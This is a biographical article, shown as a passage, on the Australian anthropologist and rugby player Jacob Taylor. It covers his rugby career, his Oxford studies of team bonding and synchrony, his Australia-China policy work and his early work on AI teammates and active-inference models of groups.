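# Jacob Taylor: from anthropology and rugby to the Brookings Institution

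## Education, rugby and China, 2006 to 2014

Jacob Taylor is an Australian anthropologist who studies how groups of people coordinate and solve problems together. He also played rugby sevens, a short, seven-a-side form of rugby union, at international level. The Brookings Institution's staff profile, *Jacob Taylor*, lists him as a fellow in its Center for Sustainable Development in Washington and as co-chair of 17 Rooms, an initiative with the Rockefeller Foundation. In 17 Rooms, small groups each work on one of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals and then compare proposals. Before he turned to policy, Taylor spent years moving between universities, rugby teams and China.

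### Mandarin, Sydney and the honours thesis

Taylor grew up in Harden-Murrumburrah, a country town in New South Wales, where he played rugby league. He took up rugby union in Year 7 at Canberra Grammar School and began Mandarin in Year 9. These details come from *Rhodes Scholar Taylor joins elite club*, an article published in late 2012 by SUSF, Sydney University's sport and fitness organisation. It is the fullest early account of his life, though other records contradict several of its dates.

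After leaving school, Taylor spent 2006 at Liaoning University in Shenyang, in northeast China. He held a "Year in China" scholarship from the Australia-China Council, a body within Australia's foreign ministry, according to a 2011 delegate profile by the Australia-China Youth Dialogue. His *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a diploma in Chinese from that year and level 6 in the HSK, the Chinese proficiency exam. He looked for somewhere to play rugby as soon as he arrived. Sun's China Daily article *Changing perceptions crucial for success* (2016) dates Taylor's first training session with the Shenyang Sport University team to April 2006. Over the next few years he trained and played with several Chinese sides, including the national team.

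He enrolled at the University of Sydney in 2007 on a cricket scholarship and played two seasons in the club's second and third grades as a left-arm medium-pace bowler. In 2007 he also played on the wing for the university's top youth rugby side, which won its competition. He missed the 2008 rugby season because he was back in China, first for a job at the Beijing Olympics and then for an exchange semester in sociology and social anthropology at Peking University. SUSF described the Olympic job as liaison officer, while Taylor lists it as supervising in Coca-Cola's hospitality programme. He switched to a rugby scholarship in 2009.

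In 2010 Taylor received a Bachelor of Arts in social anthropology and Chinese studies, with first-class honours and a University Medal. In his honours thesis, he examined why Chinese rugby players had a different "feel" for the game from players in Australia, Fiji and Kenya. A feel for the game is a player's practised sense of when to pass, where to run and what a team-mate is about to do. Rugby World, which interviewed him in 2014, described the thesis as an analysis of what the game means to Chinese players. He planned to follow it with research at Oxford, for which he said he wanted to know how culture affects the way people use their bodies.

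Sources disagree about the thesis's title. The Youth Dialogue's profile gives it as *Tackling Rugby in China*, as do Rugby World and the Australia India Youth Dialogue's 2013 profile, *Jacob Taylor*. SUSF gave the question about "feel" as the title, and so did the University of Sydney in a news item that survives as the Australia-China Youth Dialogue's *Rhodes Scholar Jacob Taylor bound for Oxford*. Those two articles share whole phrases and probably drew on the same text, so they count as little more than one source. *Tackling Rugby in China* is better supported, including by the profile closest in time to the thesis, and the longer wording reads like the research question.

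### The Australian sevens team

Taylor was in the Australian sevens squad by the end of 2009. In *Sixes and sevens*, Croker listed him among the twelve players for the Dubai tournament of 4 and 5 December, part of the World Series, an international circuit held in different countries through a season. The article is undated, but Croker mentioned Australia's 33–12 win over Wales the weekend before, which fixes the year. SUSF put his selection in 2010, after a club season in which Sydney University won the Shute Shield, the city's main competition. Croker's squad list is earlier and dates from the time of the events, and Taylor and Brookings also give 2009.

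Taylor played halfback for Australia's sevens team in the 2009/10 season and, by SUSF's count, was one of two players out of 22 to appear in every World Series tournament. World Rugby's *Big four return for Australia Sevens* lists him in the squad for London and Edinburgh in May 2010. Australia won in London, their first Cup title on the circuit since 2002 according to World Rugby's *Sevens core strength Australia profile*, and finished the series third.

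The accounts differ most on how long Taylor was vice-captain. SUSF wrote that he had been vice-captain since joining the squad, and Sun wrote that he held the post for three and a half years. Neither can be right. When Croker (2010) reported the squad for the opening of the following season, Bernard Foley was captain, Ed Jenkins was vice-captain, and Taylor was not among the twelve players. Australian Associated Press (2011), in *Ed Jenkins to lead Australia at inaugural Gold Coast Sevens*, described Jenkins as the previous season's vice-captain when he became captain on 3 November 2011. Taylor appears as his deputy later that month, in the agency's *Australian Sevens team named for Gold Coast Sevens* (2011).

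Eight of the twelve players in that Gold Coast squad were new to international sevens. Injuries had thinned the team, and the coach, Michael O'Connor, said that more of the burden would fall on experienced players such as Jenkins and Taylor. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell later wrote that Taylor was vice-captain for the 2011 circuit, and the University of Sydney still called him vice-captain in late 2012, which makes his term about a year. Sun's figure of three and a half years may cover his whole sevens career, which Rugby World put at more than three years.

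Sources differ on when that career ended. Taylor's CV lists him as a professional sevens player from 2009 to 2012, but his Brookings profile has him representing Australia until 2013. In late 2012 he had an injured shoulder but hoped to play in the World Cup in Moscow the following June. Sun wrote that the injury forced him out of the professional game in 2013. He most likely played his last matches for Australia in 2012 and gave up on a return in 2013.

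### Youth work and Australia-China groups

Taylor was also a youth worker at Glebe Youth Service in Sydney from 2008 to 2012, according to his CV, the only source for the job. He tutored in social sciences at the university from 2010, and by 2011 he was helping the Australian Rugby Union draw up a strategy for the Asia-Pacific.

Taylor first became involved in policy through the Australia-China Youth Dialogue, which had brought together Australians and Chinese aged 18 to 35 since 2010. He attended as a delegate in 2011 and then helped to run it. He says his role as design and innovation manager began in 2011, while the Australia India Youth Dialogue says he joined the organisers in 2012.

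The 2011 delegates wrote a submission to "Australia in the Asian Century", a government policy white paper led by Ken Henry, a former head of the Australian Treasury. In the foreword to the Australia-China Youth Dialogue's *ACYD White Paper Submission*, dated February 2012, the forum's founder, Henry Makeham, set out the central argument that Australia needed an "Austral-Asian narrative", a story about itself as a multicultural nation in Asia, at ease with its past and its future. Makeham wrote that these were young people's perspectives and did not necessarily represent those of the forum's executive or sponsors.

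SUSF and the University of Sydney both accurately called Taylor a co-author of the submission, though he was one of several. The Australia-China Youth Dialogue's *2012 ACYD Speaker List* credits Dominic Meagher, an economist at the Australian National University, as lead author. In an October 2012 speech, published on the website of the Australian Embassy in China, the Australian ambassador in Beijing praised the submission's quality and the delegates' own research and polling. The ambassador was addressing the Dialogue's participants, so the praise is weak evidence that the submission influenced the government. The 320-page white paper came out on 28 October, as The China Story's *Australia in the Asian Century White Paper* recounts.

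Taylor also co-founded the Engaging China Project in 2012 and managed it in New South Wales. Its volunteers were mostly young Mandarin speakers who had lived, worked or studied in China. They ran workshops in high schools for students aged 15 to 18, and for teachers and parents, according to the Australia-China Youth Dialogue, a sister organisation. These were youth and volunteer roles, not government posts.

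### The Rhodes Scholarship and the Oxford master's

In late 2012 Taylor won the Rhodes Scholarship for New South Wales. The scholarships pay tuition and living costs at Oxford for 83 students a year, nine of them from Australia. SUSF called him the Rhodes Scholar for 2012, but the Rhodes Trust's *2015 Rhodes Scholar Magazine* (2015) and the honour roll in the University of Sydney's *Sydney graduate announced as NSW Rhodes Scholar* (2016) list him under 2013, the year he went to Oxford. The Trust runs the scheme, so 2013 is the year to use. Before his first term he returned to China to coach the country's under-18 sevens team for the Asian Youth Games in Nanjing.

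Sources also differ on the name of his master's degree. He took an MSc in Cognitive and Evolutionary Anthropology, which he finished in 2014. His CV and the Brookings profile agree on this, and Cherwell gave the same name while he was still on the course. The University of Sydney had announced in 2012 that he would take a master's in neuroanthropology, which studies how the brain and body interact with their physical, social and cultural surroundings. That term described his plans and interests. Sun used it as the name of the degree in 2016, and also mistakenly wrote that Taylor was still a master's student in January 2016.

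For his master's thesis, Taylor studied the Oxford University rugby club, of which he was a member. He called the approach auto-ethnographic, meaning that the researcher belongs to the group under study and learns partly by participating. In Gallagher's *Jacob takes well-trodden Rhodes to Twickenham*, published in The Rugby Paper in November 2014, Taylor said the thesis was about the mechanisms by which group exercise bonds people socially. By then he had begun a doctorate on the same broad topic, supervised by the anthropologist Emma Cohen. Rugby World quoted him at about the same time as saying he was "doing a masters now", but his CV and the interview with Gallagher both contradict this.

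### Captain of Oxford

The high point of Oxford's rugby season is the Varsity Match against Cambridge in December. Taylor played in the 2013 match, in his first year, and Oxford won 33–15 despite having only fourteen men for the last half hour. His team-mates elected him captain for 2014 after six hours of discussion and voting. He was the sixth Australian captain in twelve seasons and the first Rhodes Scholar captain since 1982. A foot fracture delayed the start of his season, though he went on the team's tour of Russia.

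Shortly before the 2014 match, Taylor told Rugby World what he thought turned good players into a team. The conversation began with a story from his predecessor, John Carter, who had been unhappy with how much time the players spent on their phones during a tour to Biarritz the year before. The squad went surfing, and waves much bigger than expected frightened the players. Carter thought the experience had brought them closer.

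Taylor agreed, saying that people who share a threatening or euphoric experience have to rely on one another and get to know each other as more than players. Any team will reach that point eventually, he said, but Oxford had about three months and had to deliberately speed up the process. He estimated that the previous year's players had spent 25 to 30 hours a week together, counting meals, gym sessions and physiotherapy as well as time on the field. He considered this more important than technique. Everyone in the squad could catch and pass, but it was hard "to gel that team, to achieve that click".

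*Oxford in blemished win*, Rugby365's report on the 2013 match, attributed the victory instead to a dominant scrum and to a side with thirteen players back from the year before. A surfing trip recalled after a win is not evidence of how much the bonding added to those advantages. Taylor's remarks matter mainly because they describe in everyday terms the problem he later studied among professional players in China for his doctoral thesis, *When the team clicks*.

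Taylor played at full-back when Oxford beat Cambridge 43–6 at Twickenham on 11 December 2014, and one of his runs helped to set up the fourth of Oxford's six tries, according to Sydney Uni Rugby's *Oxford University 43 (17) Cambridge University 6 (6)*. Oxford led 17–6 at half-time, and Cambridge did not score a try. The win was the biggest in the history of the fixture, according to the University of Oxford's *Ruthless Dark Blues break Varsity record* (2014) and Sky Sports' *Varsity Match*. It was also Oxford's fifth in a row, which no Oxford side had managed before.

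Taylor wrote about the season for the Rhodes Trust's magazine. He said everything had "clicked" on the day because 23 people had been willing to make themselves vulnerable to each other, then twice qualified this with the phrase "so the story goes". Each Oxford captain since 1948 has left a handwritten entry in a club diary, and Taylor had noticed that the old entries were calm and showed none of the season's doubt. In his own entry, he tried to record how events had felt before he knew how they would end.

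In *Jacob Taylor and the "Other" University Match*, Dearlove (2016) reported that Taylor also recalled the players sitting in a church after a hill-running session and talking about what made them weak. The article, on the website of the Australian rugby players' association, is dated September 2016, but Dearlove must have written it in 2015, since he called the December 2014 match the most recent one and looked ahead to Taylor's return to Oxford in 2016. Taylor had described 2014 as the last year of his rugby career, but he told Dearlove that he would "see how the body is" after studying in China.

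## Research on why teams bond and perform

As captain of Oxford, Taylor had wanted to know how a squad achieves "that click". He took up the same problem in his research there, studying how people who move and strain together become close, and whether closeness helps them perform. Psychologists use the term joint action for two or more people coordinating what they do, moment by moment, as in carrying a sofa downstairs or making a passing move in rugby. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, joint action depends on people's ability to share a picture of the task, predict each other's actions and combine the effects of their own actions with those of others. Social bonding is the growth of closeness, trust and willingness to cooperate among members of a group.

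Most experiments on the link between the two use synchrony, in which people make the same movements at the same time, as marching soldiers do. *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Rennung and Göritz, 2016) traces the idea that synchrony binds groups to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who wrote in 1912 about the shared excitement of collective rituals. Psychologists have since proposed several mechanisms. When two people clap in time, each sees and hears the other's clap while feeling their own, which may blur the boundary between self and other. Moving well together may also show group members that they can cooperate, which makes them trust one another more.

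### Two experiments with rowers and rugby players

Taylor, his supervisor Emma Cohen and their Oxford colleague Arran Davis were interested in effort as well as timing. Moderately hard exercise activates the body's own opioids and endocannabinoids, chemicals that dull pain and give pleasure. Both also play a part in bonding among mammals. In *Social Bonds and Exercise* (Davis, Taylor and Cohen, 2015), they therefore tested whether effort, synchrony or both would make strangers more cooperative.

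They analysed results from 68 Oxford students, most of whom barely knew each other. The students rowed for 30 minutes in groups of three, on machines half a metre apart, following a beat in wireless headphones. Some groups rowed at a low intensity, averaging 16.5 strokes and 111 heartbeats a minute, and others at a moderate one, averaging 24 strokes and 143 heartbeats. In the synchronous groups, all three rowers heard the same beat. In the other groups, they heard different beats with the same average rate.

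The students then played a public goods game, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each player gains by holding back. Each student received £5 and decided in private how much to put into a group fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and split it equally among the three, including anyone who had given nothing. If *g* is a player's own gift and *G* is the total of all three gifts, the player ends with:

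£5 − *g* + (1.5 × *G*) ÷ 3, or £5 − *g* + 0.5*G*

Each pound given therefore returns 50p to the giver and brings 50p to each of the other two. Three players who give everything end with £7.50 each, and three who keep everything end with £5. If two give everything and one gives nothing, the £10 given grows to £15, and each player receives £5. The player who gave nothing then has £10, and the two givers have £5 each. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing, whatever the others did.

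Students who had rowed at moderate intensity gave £3.65 on average, compared with £2.65 for those who had rowed at low intensity. The difference is 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is conventionally considered a medium effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pounds ran from 19p to £1.81, so the estimate is imprecise. More than a third of the students gave the full £5 and might have given more without that limit. Davis and colleagues accounted for this with a regression designed for capped data, and intensity still had a significant effect.

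Synchrony had no significant effect on the gifts, either alone or combined with intensity. The rowers each followed a beat in their own headphones, and the researchers suggested that synchrony increases cooperation mainly when people intend to move together.

The students also answered six questions on topics such as how close they felt to the others and how much they trusted and liked them. Intensity and synchrony made no significant difference to the answers. Neither factor affected how much pressure students could bear from an inflating blood-pressure cuff, an indirect measure of the body's painkilling chemicals. The experiment therefore did not support the chemical explanation that had partly inspired it.

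Davis and colleagues argued that behaviour in the game measured bonding better than answers on a scale did. But people can be generous without feeling close. The researchers themselves suggested that students who had worked hard may instead have taken their own effort as a sign of commitment to the group and given money accordingly. They acknowledged that nobody knows how well such games predict cooperation in other parts of life.

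The experiment also had a practical weakness. When students cancelled late, a man working with the researchers took their place. He knew the hypotheses and rowed with 32 students from the small sample of 68, spread unevenly across the conditions. The researchers excluded his own responses from the analysis. They thought his influence on the others was negligible because he learned the condition only when rowing began and the rowers did not talk, but they still listed him as a possible source of bias.

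In the second experiment they reversed the question and tested whether existing bonds improve performance. Over five weeks, 25 men from the Oxford University rugby club took a hard running test after three kinds of six-minute warm-up: alone, with a team-mate moving in time, and with a team-mate moving out of time. Five of the men completed only two of the three. Partners did squats, push-ups and other exercises two metres apart, each at the edge of the other's vision. They then ran alone at separate ends of the field, so any benefit had to outlast the warm-up.

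| Warm-up | Average total running time |
|---|---|
| With a team-mate, in time | 252.5 seconds |
| Alone | 256.7 seconds |
| With a team-mate, out of time | 259.1 seconds |

The men ran 6.6 seconds faster after the synchronous warm-up than after the non-synchronous one, an improvement of about 2.5% (*d* = 0.43). The 4.2-second advantage over warming up alone was not statistically significant.

The researchers proposed that synchrony had worked as a "social placebo", in which a reminder of support from team-mates changes how the brain handles pain and fatigue and so lets an athlete push harder. The runners rated their exertion similarly after all three warm-ups, which fits this explanation, but their pain thresholds were also similar, which does not support it.

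Wadham College's *Performance-enhancing friends. Social bonds and exercise* (2015), a news item from Cohen's and Davis's college, presented the result as evidence that people perform better when they exercise with friends. This overstates the finding, because all the runners were team-mates, so the experiment did not compare friends with strangers. Even the slowest times came after a warm-up with a team-mate. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that moving out of time may itself have hurt performance by making players more aware of the boundary between themselves and their partner.

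### Fieldwork with professional players in China

Taylor's doctorate examined how rugby players coordinate, which they rarely do by moving in unison. In a pass, for example, two players do different things that fit together. Taylor returned to Beijing in October 2015 for a planned six months of research, and coached the city's sevens team part-time, as Sun reported.

Taylor's other work in Chinese rugby overlapped with his doctorate. His CV lists him as an expert commentator for the state broadcaster CCTV during the 2015 Rugby World Cup, as co-founder and international director of Elite Rugby from 2016 to 2019, and as an international consultant to the Chinese Olympic Committee in 2017 and 2018. In his interview with Sun, he said rugby in China had potential outside competition, as an educational activity that children enjoyed, but that its main difficulty was a reputation for danger. He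 thought it would appeal to Beijing parents whose children were going on to schools in England and Australia, where the game would give them something in common with classmates.

Coaching gave Taylor access to the sport that few anthropologists have. It also made him part of the world he was studying, and players may answer a coach differently than they would answer a stranger.

Taylor's thesis, *When the team clicks*, combines ethnography (close observation of a group over time) with surveys and a field experiment. He defined team click as a "visceral and agentic experience of optimal performance in joint action", meaning that players feel it in the body and feel that they are making it happen.

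The theory starts from players' uncertainty about exactly what their team-mates will do next. A team deals with this by coordinating its movements and communicating. When players sense that the coordination is succeeding, they may experience click, which makes them feel closer to one another. Taylor thought that doing better than expected might be especially important. For example, a side that expects to lose the ball under pressure but completes a long run of passes has more reason to feel click than a side for which such passing is routine. He saw click as a physical foundation on which a group can build the more elaborate forms of bonding found in its culture.

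The survey results fitted the theory. *Social bonding through joint action*, a paper from the same research, reports an initial test among professional players at one national tournament. Players who thought their team had coordinated more successfully also reported stronger bonds, and team click mediated the relationship. Taylor's CV lists a 2024 preprint with Cohen that is probably a later version of the paper, with "visceral interdependence" as the mediator in its title. The abstracts of the thesis and the earlier paper give the direction of the results but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so they don't show how strong the relationship was.

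Click mediates the relationship if perceived success is linked to bonding at least partly through click. Researchers usually test this with two regressions. The first estimates how much click rises with each extra point of perceived success. The second estimates how much bonding rises with each extra point of click, among players who rate their team's success equally. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect. For example, if the estimates were 0.5 and 0.6 (invented numbers), the indirect effect would be 0.3. If bonding rose by 0.4 in total with each point of perceived success, click would account for three-quarters of the link.

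This arithmetic, based on a survey at a single tournament, cannot establish what caused what. All three measures were the players' own judgements, and a win could have raised them all. Close team-mates might also judge their coordination more generously, or really coordinate better. *Work together, move together*, a later study of synchrony, reports an effect in that direction, with cooperation and rapport leading people to move more in time with each other. Teams that have trained together for years may also be both skilful and close without either causing the other.

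An experiment can do better if the researcher changes how well players coordinate and then measures the effects. Taylor's field experiment was a step in this direction, but he concluded in his thesis that researchers needed to isolate the causes of click and bonding more precisely. He and Cohen related the findings to theories that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and he later used these theories in a computer model of collective intelligence.

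### A team challenge on Dartmoor

Taylor also worked with Cohen and Davis on a survey of teenagers in the Ten Tors Challenge, an annual expedition on Dartmoor in southwest England. Teams of six walk 35, 45 or 55 miles in two days, carrying what they need and camping overnight. *Interdependence, bonding and support are associated with improved mental wellbeing* (Cohen, Davis and Taylor, 2022) draws on answers from 226 participants aged 13 to 19 in the 2017 event. The teenagers filled in questionnaires about a week before the event, on the evening before it, at the finish and about a week afterwards, though not everyone completed all four.

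Average wellbeing rose from 3.77 to 3.85 on a five-point scale. The increase was statistically significant but small compared with the typical variation between teenagers, which was about half a point. It was larger among those who felt closer to their team at the finish and those more satisfied with their own and the team's performance.

The survey covered two related parts of the theory, though not team click itself. Teenagers felt closer to their team at the finish if they had needed and helped each other more. They also felt closer if the team had done better than they expected, even after Cohen and colleagues allowed for how each had done individually. The evidence on expectations was weak, with a *p*-value of 0.045, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Support from others had a much clearer association with bonding.

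The average bonding score rose from 5.34 on the eve of the event to 5.65 at the end, then fell below its starting level to 5.05 about a week later. The researchers suggested that team relationships had been unusually intense going into the event and had loosened soon afterwards.

Teenagers who felt closer to their team beforehand, or expected more support from it, did not report less pain and fatigue during the walk. This does not fit well with the social placebo idea, but Cohen and colleagues suggested that any protection from pain and fatigue might appear only under greater physical strain.

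The survey had no comparison group of teenagers who stayed at home, so it cannot show that the event caused the rise in wellbeing. The participants were also in good spirits and close to their teams before they set out. The researchers acknowledged that the survey does not show whether a weekend of this kind would help a lonely or depressed teenager.

Before the paper came out, Taylor was a postdoctoral associate in Oxford's Social Body Lab from 2019 to 2021, according to his CV. The lab studies how collective activity, bonding and health affect one another, in settings from playground games to professional sport. It includes team click in its account of how exertion, coordination and shared success lead to bonding and mental wellbeing. On its *Research* page, the lab still poses the origin of team click as a question, and the evidence has not settled it.

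### Later evidence on synchrony and cooperation

The rowing experiment's null result for synchrony differed from the trend in research at the time. Rennung and Göritz combined 60 experiments and found that synchrony had a medium-sized effect on both friendly attitudes and helpful behaviour. Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia (2017) combined 42 studies with 4,327 participants and found a medium effect on helpful behaviour and a small-to-medium effect on feelings of bonding.

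These averages come mostly from experiments in which the person running the session knew which participants had moved in synchrony and could have unintentionally treated them differently. *Beyond unison* (Romero-Naranjo, 2026) points out that only nine of the experiments measuring behaviour in the 2016 analysis had an experimenter who did not know. Across those nine, the effect on behaviour was indistinguishable from zero, while an effect on attitudes remained. Nine experiments are too few to rule out an effect on behaviour, but they make the medium-sized average hard to rely on.

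Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022) argued in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* that participants' own expectations could also produce the results. They described a well-known experiment to 216 people who had not taken part in it. In the experiment, students walked around a campus either in step or normally. The people surveyed predicted that walking in step would make the students feel more connected and trusting, but no happier, which was the same pattern the real walkers had reported. The survey covered only feelings, so it did not test whether people also expect synchrony to change behaviour.

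Cohen was one of the researchers who replied in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect* (Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues, 2023). They pointed to studies of infants, who are unlikely to guess what a psychologist wants. In one, 14-month-olds were more helpful after an adult had bounced them in time with another person, even though different experimenters ran the bouncing and the helping task. In a virtual-reality experiment, people felt closer to computer-generated partners who moved in time with them, even though neither participants nor experimenters knew the condition. The researchers also argued that people may expect synchrony to bring them closer because they have experienced it doing so. Their examples make it unlikely that expectation explains the whole effect, but do not show how large the remaining effect is.

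The rowing experiment found no effect of synchrony, so expectation cannot have inflated one there. Expectation is a more serious concern for the running test, because the players could see whether their partner was moving in time. A player who thought the out-of-time warm-up was poor might have run more slowly for that reason alone. The social placebo is itself a theory about expectation, so the difficulty is showing that the players' bonds were involved.

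Comparing identical movements with coordinated but different ones is more useful for understanding rugby. *Synchronous and anti-phase drumming elicit similar prosocial behavior ratings* reports much higher ratings of cooperation for drumming together than for drumming alone, whether the drummers struck at the same time or alternately. The Center for Mind and Culture's *Rhythm, Synchrony and Complex Social Coordination* describes a 2018 experiment by Connor Wood, Catherine Caldwell-Harris and Anna Stopa in which synchrony made groups worse at a task that required members to depend on one another. Rugby, with its separate positions and constant adjustments, is more like that task than like three people rowing to the same beat.

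## Asia policy and an AI teammate project, 2018 to 2021

Taylor began working on Asia policy in 2018, while finishing his doctorate on rugby players in China. Within three years he had also advised a US defence project on AI and helped build a computer model of how groups solve problems.

### The parliamentary fellowship

Taylor lists himself as the first Australian fellow of the Australia-China National Parliamentary Fellowship Program, in 2018. Australian fellows went to Beijing largely to do research. The Chinese Studies Association of Australia told applicants in *National Parliamentary Fellowship Program China 2019* (2019) that they would spend two to three months on their own policy research with mentors at Peking University, where Taylor had been an exchange student in 2008. They would also attend events at the university and at think-tanks in the city. The programme was for postgraduates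 and recent graduates. It paid for flights and accommodation and provided a monthly stipend.

An undated notice from the association, CSAA's *National Parliamentary Fellowship Program in China*, describes the program slightly differently, with two Australians a year spending three months in Beijing and working "with local politicians". The notices also list different funders. The 2019 notice lists the Australia-China Council and the Australian National University, while the undated one lists only the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The council was part of the department, so on either account the Australian government paid at least some of the cost.

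Chinese fellows also travelled to Australia. The Australian National University's application form for Chinese citizens, *2018 National Parliamentary Fellowships Program*, included a question about what they hoped to gain from a placement with a member of the Australian Parliament. *Australia Parliamentary Fellowship*, a page by the Japan Center for International Exchange, describes a parallel scheme in which Australians worked as interns in the Japanese parliament. Taylor's topic in Beijing and any contact he had with politicians there are undocumented. He lists the fellowship among his honours. His CV includes no government post, and no other record from these years shows one.

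### The Australia-China Commission

The fellowship was a programme of the East Asian Bureau of Economic Research, a research network at the Australian National University. In 2018 Taylor became a visiting research fellow at the closely related Asian Bureau of Economic Research, in the university's Crawford School of Public Policy. He was its programme coordinator from 2019 to 2020. These roles brought him into a group of economists around Peter Drysdale, who headed the East Asian bureau.

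Taylor's CV lists a May 2018 working paper with Drysdale and Y. Zhang, *The Proposal for an Australia-China Commission*. Two years earlier, Drysdale and Zhang Xiaoqiang, a former vice-minister in China's planning agency, had recommended such a commission in a joint economic report, which its backers handed to the Australian prime minister and the Chinese premier, as CityNews reported.

In *The Australia–China Commission*, Drysdale and Zhang (2016) proposed an independent organisation that would run exchanges between the two countries' officials, politicians, academics, businesses and communities. A treaty would establish it, and both governments would provide its core funding. They argued that trade was moving beyond the commodities boom into services, technology and investment, which require more people who understand the other country and know their counterparts there. As a volunteer in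 the Australia-China Youth Dialogue, Taylor had pursued much the same aim.

It is unclear what Taylor added in 2018. The East Asian Bureau of Economic Research's *Publications* list, which runs from November 2017 to October 2020, does not include the paper. The commission is therefore best seen as Drysdale and Zhang Xiaoqiang's proposal, which Taylor joined later.

### A plan for Asia after COVID-19

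Taylor's part in the bureau's pandemic work is better documented. On 3 June 2020 the bureau published a plan for Asian governments to coordinate their response to COVID-19. The contributors included a former Indonesian finance minister and the head of the secretariat of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

In *An Asian strategy for recovery and reconstruction after COVID-19*, Basri, Bery and colleagues (2020) argued that the pandemic had hit supply, demand and finance at once, and that countries acting alone would deepen the slump. They thought Asia should lead the recovery because it was large, could reopen early and had more to lose from protectionism. Trade equalled 57% of output in East Asia and the Pacific in 2017, double the US figure.

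Their financial proposals addressed a shortage of foreign currency. In a swap arrangement, two central banks lend each other their currencies, which gives each a reserve to draw on in a crisis. The US Federal Reserve had such arrangements with some Asian countries but not all, so Basri and colleagues wanted Asian central banks to expand their own. They also wanted the International Monetary Fund to issue more Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that member countries can exchange for hard currency.

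They asked governments to jointly fund tests, treatments and vaccines, keep medical supplies and food moving across borders, and agree on health certificates for travellers. They also called for common rules on data sharing and privacy, and urged 15 countries to immediately conclude a trade agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), and leave it open for India to join later.

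Records differ on whether Taylor was an author. *Post COVID-19 Asia Strategy* names nine contributing experts and lists Taylor separately, with Drysdale, in a five-person "convening secretariat". The East Asian bureau's page for the document lists all 14 people as authors, while the university repository's entry lists only ten, without Taylor. He was clearly on the team that produced the plan, but nothing links him to a particular proposal.

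The East Asian bureau also lists him as an author of a November 2020 paper with Chinese researchers, which is missing from his CV. *An Australia–China Strategy for Cooperation on Recovery and Reconstruction after COVID-19* (Drysdale, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) took up the same theme when relations between the two governments were poor. Drysdale said in the Australian National University's *Pandemic plan shot in the arm Australia-China relations need* that working with other Asian countries could be the "circuit breaker" that allowed repairs to the relationship to begin.

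### Resilience and security

Taylor's own views are clearest in *What resilience really means as a guide for Australian policymaking*, an article published in July 2020 by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think-tank in Sydney. The Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, had just presented a new defence plan as a way to build national resilience. Taylor objected that the government was confusing resilience with security.

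Taylor took his definition of resilience from complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts. A resilient system can recover from shocks, which requires balancing a stable structure with openness to new information. A country that deals mainly with its allies may feel safer, Taylor argued, but it learns less about the rest of the world and so becomes easier to surprise. His example was a proposal to use the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing network of English-speaking countries, to compare economic responses to the pandemic. He thought Australia would learn more from South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Indonesia and even China, several of which had controlled the virus and were about to reopen.

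Taylor concluded that Australia should work through regional and global institutions, and supported this with examples from biology. He wrote that cell walls coordinate an organism's resources, that the neocortex coordinates neurons, and that any such system must "be informed, or die". The comparison explains what he meant by resilience, but it is weak evidence for a foreign policy because cells in one body share a fate, while states may use openness against each other. Defence Connect, an Australian trade publication, discussed the article in the context of Beijing punishing Australia for seeking an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Taylor acknowledged that engagement could bring risks and wanted it alongside security measures, but he did not say how Australia should respond to that kind of pressure from a trading partner.

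He also gave the example that RCEP could give countries such as Australia and India political cover to work with China, although in the bureau's plan Basri and colleagues had treated India only as a possible future member.

### The ASIST programme

Taylor's first recorded work on AI was from 2019 to 2020, when he was a consulting scientist on Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) through the American contractor Aptima. ASIST was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The programme's purpose was to develop socially intelligent AI, according to Taylor's contributor biography at the Lowy Institute.

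ASIST's researchers wanted an AI system that could watch a team at work, infer what its members knew and intended, and offer useful advice. They tested their systems in the video game Minecraft, where people with different roles searched a damaged building for victims. The early studies focused on observing players and predicting their actions. The researchers added AI advisers to the teams in later studies, after the dates Taylor gives for his role, so the advisers' performance cannot be used to judge his work.

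The only output he lists from the project is a 2020 working paper with J. Freeman, *A free energy model of social intelligence in Human-Machine teams*. The title refers to the theory behind the model he published in 2021, but that model was separate work, and he and his co-authors reported no external funding for it.

### A model of two agents

In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) tried to connect what individuals do with how well their group performs. An analysis of 1,356 groups had found that social perceptiveness, or skill at reading other people, strongly predicted a group's collective intelligence. But such studies usually summarise behaviour after the fact, which makes it hard to see how the skill helps from moment to moment, whereas in a simulation researchers can switch an ability on and watch what changes.

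Taylor helped devise the model and wrote the first draft with Rafael Kaufmann, an independent researcher. Kaufmann and Pranav Gupta, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the software. A poster about the work won an award at a collective intelligence conference in 2021.

The model uses active inference, a theory in which an agent constantly tries to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses. It can revise its beliefs, or it can act so that the world comes closer to what it wants. The measure of mismatch is called free energy:

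*F* = the sum, over every possible position *x*, of *q*(*x*) × ln[*q*(*x*) ÷ *p*(*x*, *s*)]

Here *q*(*x*) is the probability the agent assigns to being at *x*, and *p*(*x*, *s*) is the probability, according to its model of the world, of being at *x* and receiving the signal *s*.

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be near food or far from it. Its sensor fires 80% of the time near food and 20% of the time far away (invented numbers). The probability of being near food and getting a signal is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the probability of being far away and getting one is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. If the sensor fires and the agent keeps its 50–50 belief, free energy is 0.92. If the agent changes its belief to 80–20 in favour of being near food, free energy falls to 0.69, the lowest possible value. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same 80–20 belief.

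The agent chooses a move by repeating the calculation with its target position in place of its estimated position. It compares moving left, moving right and staying still, and picks the option with the lowest free energy.

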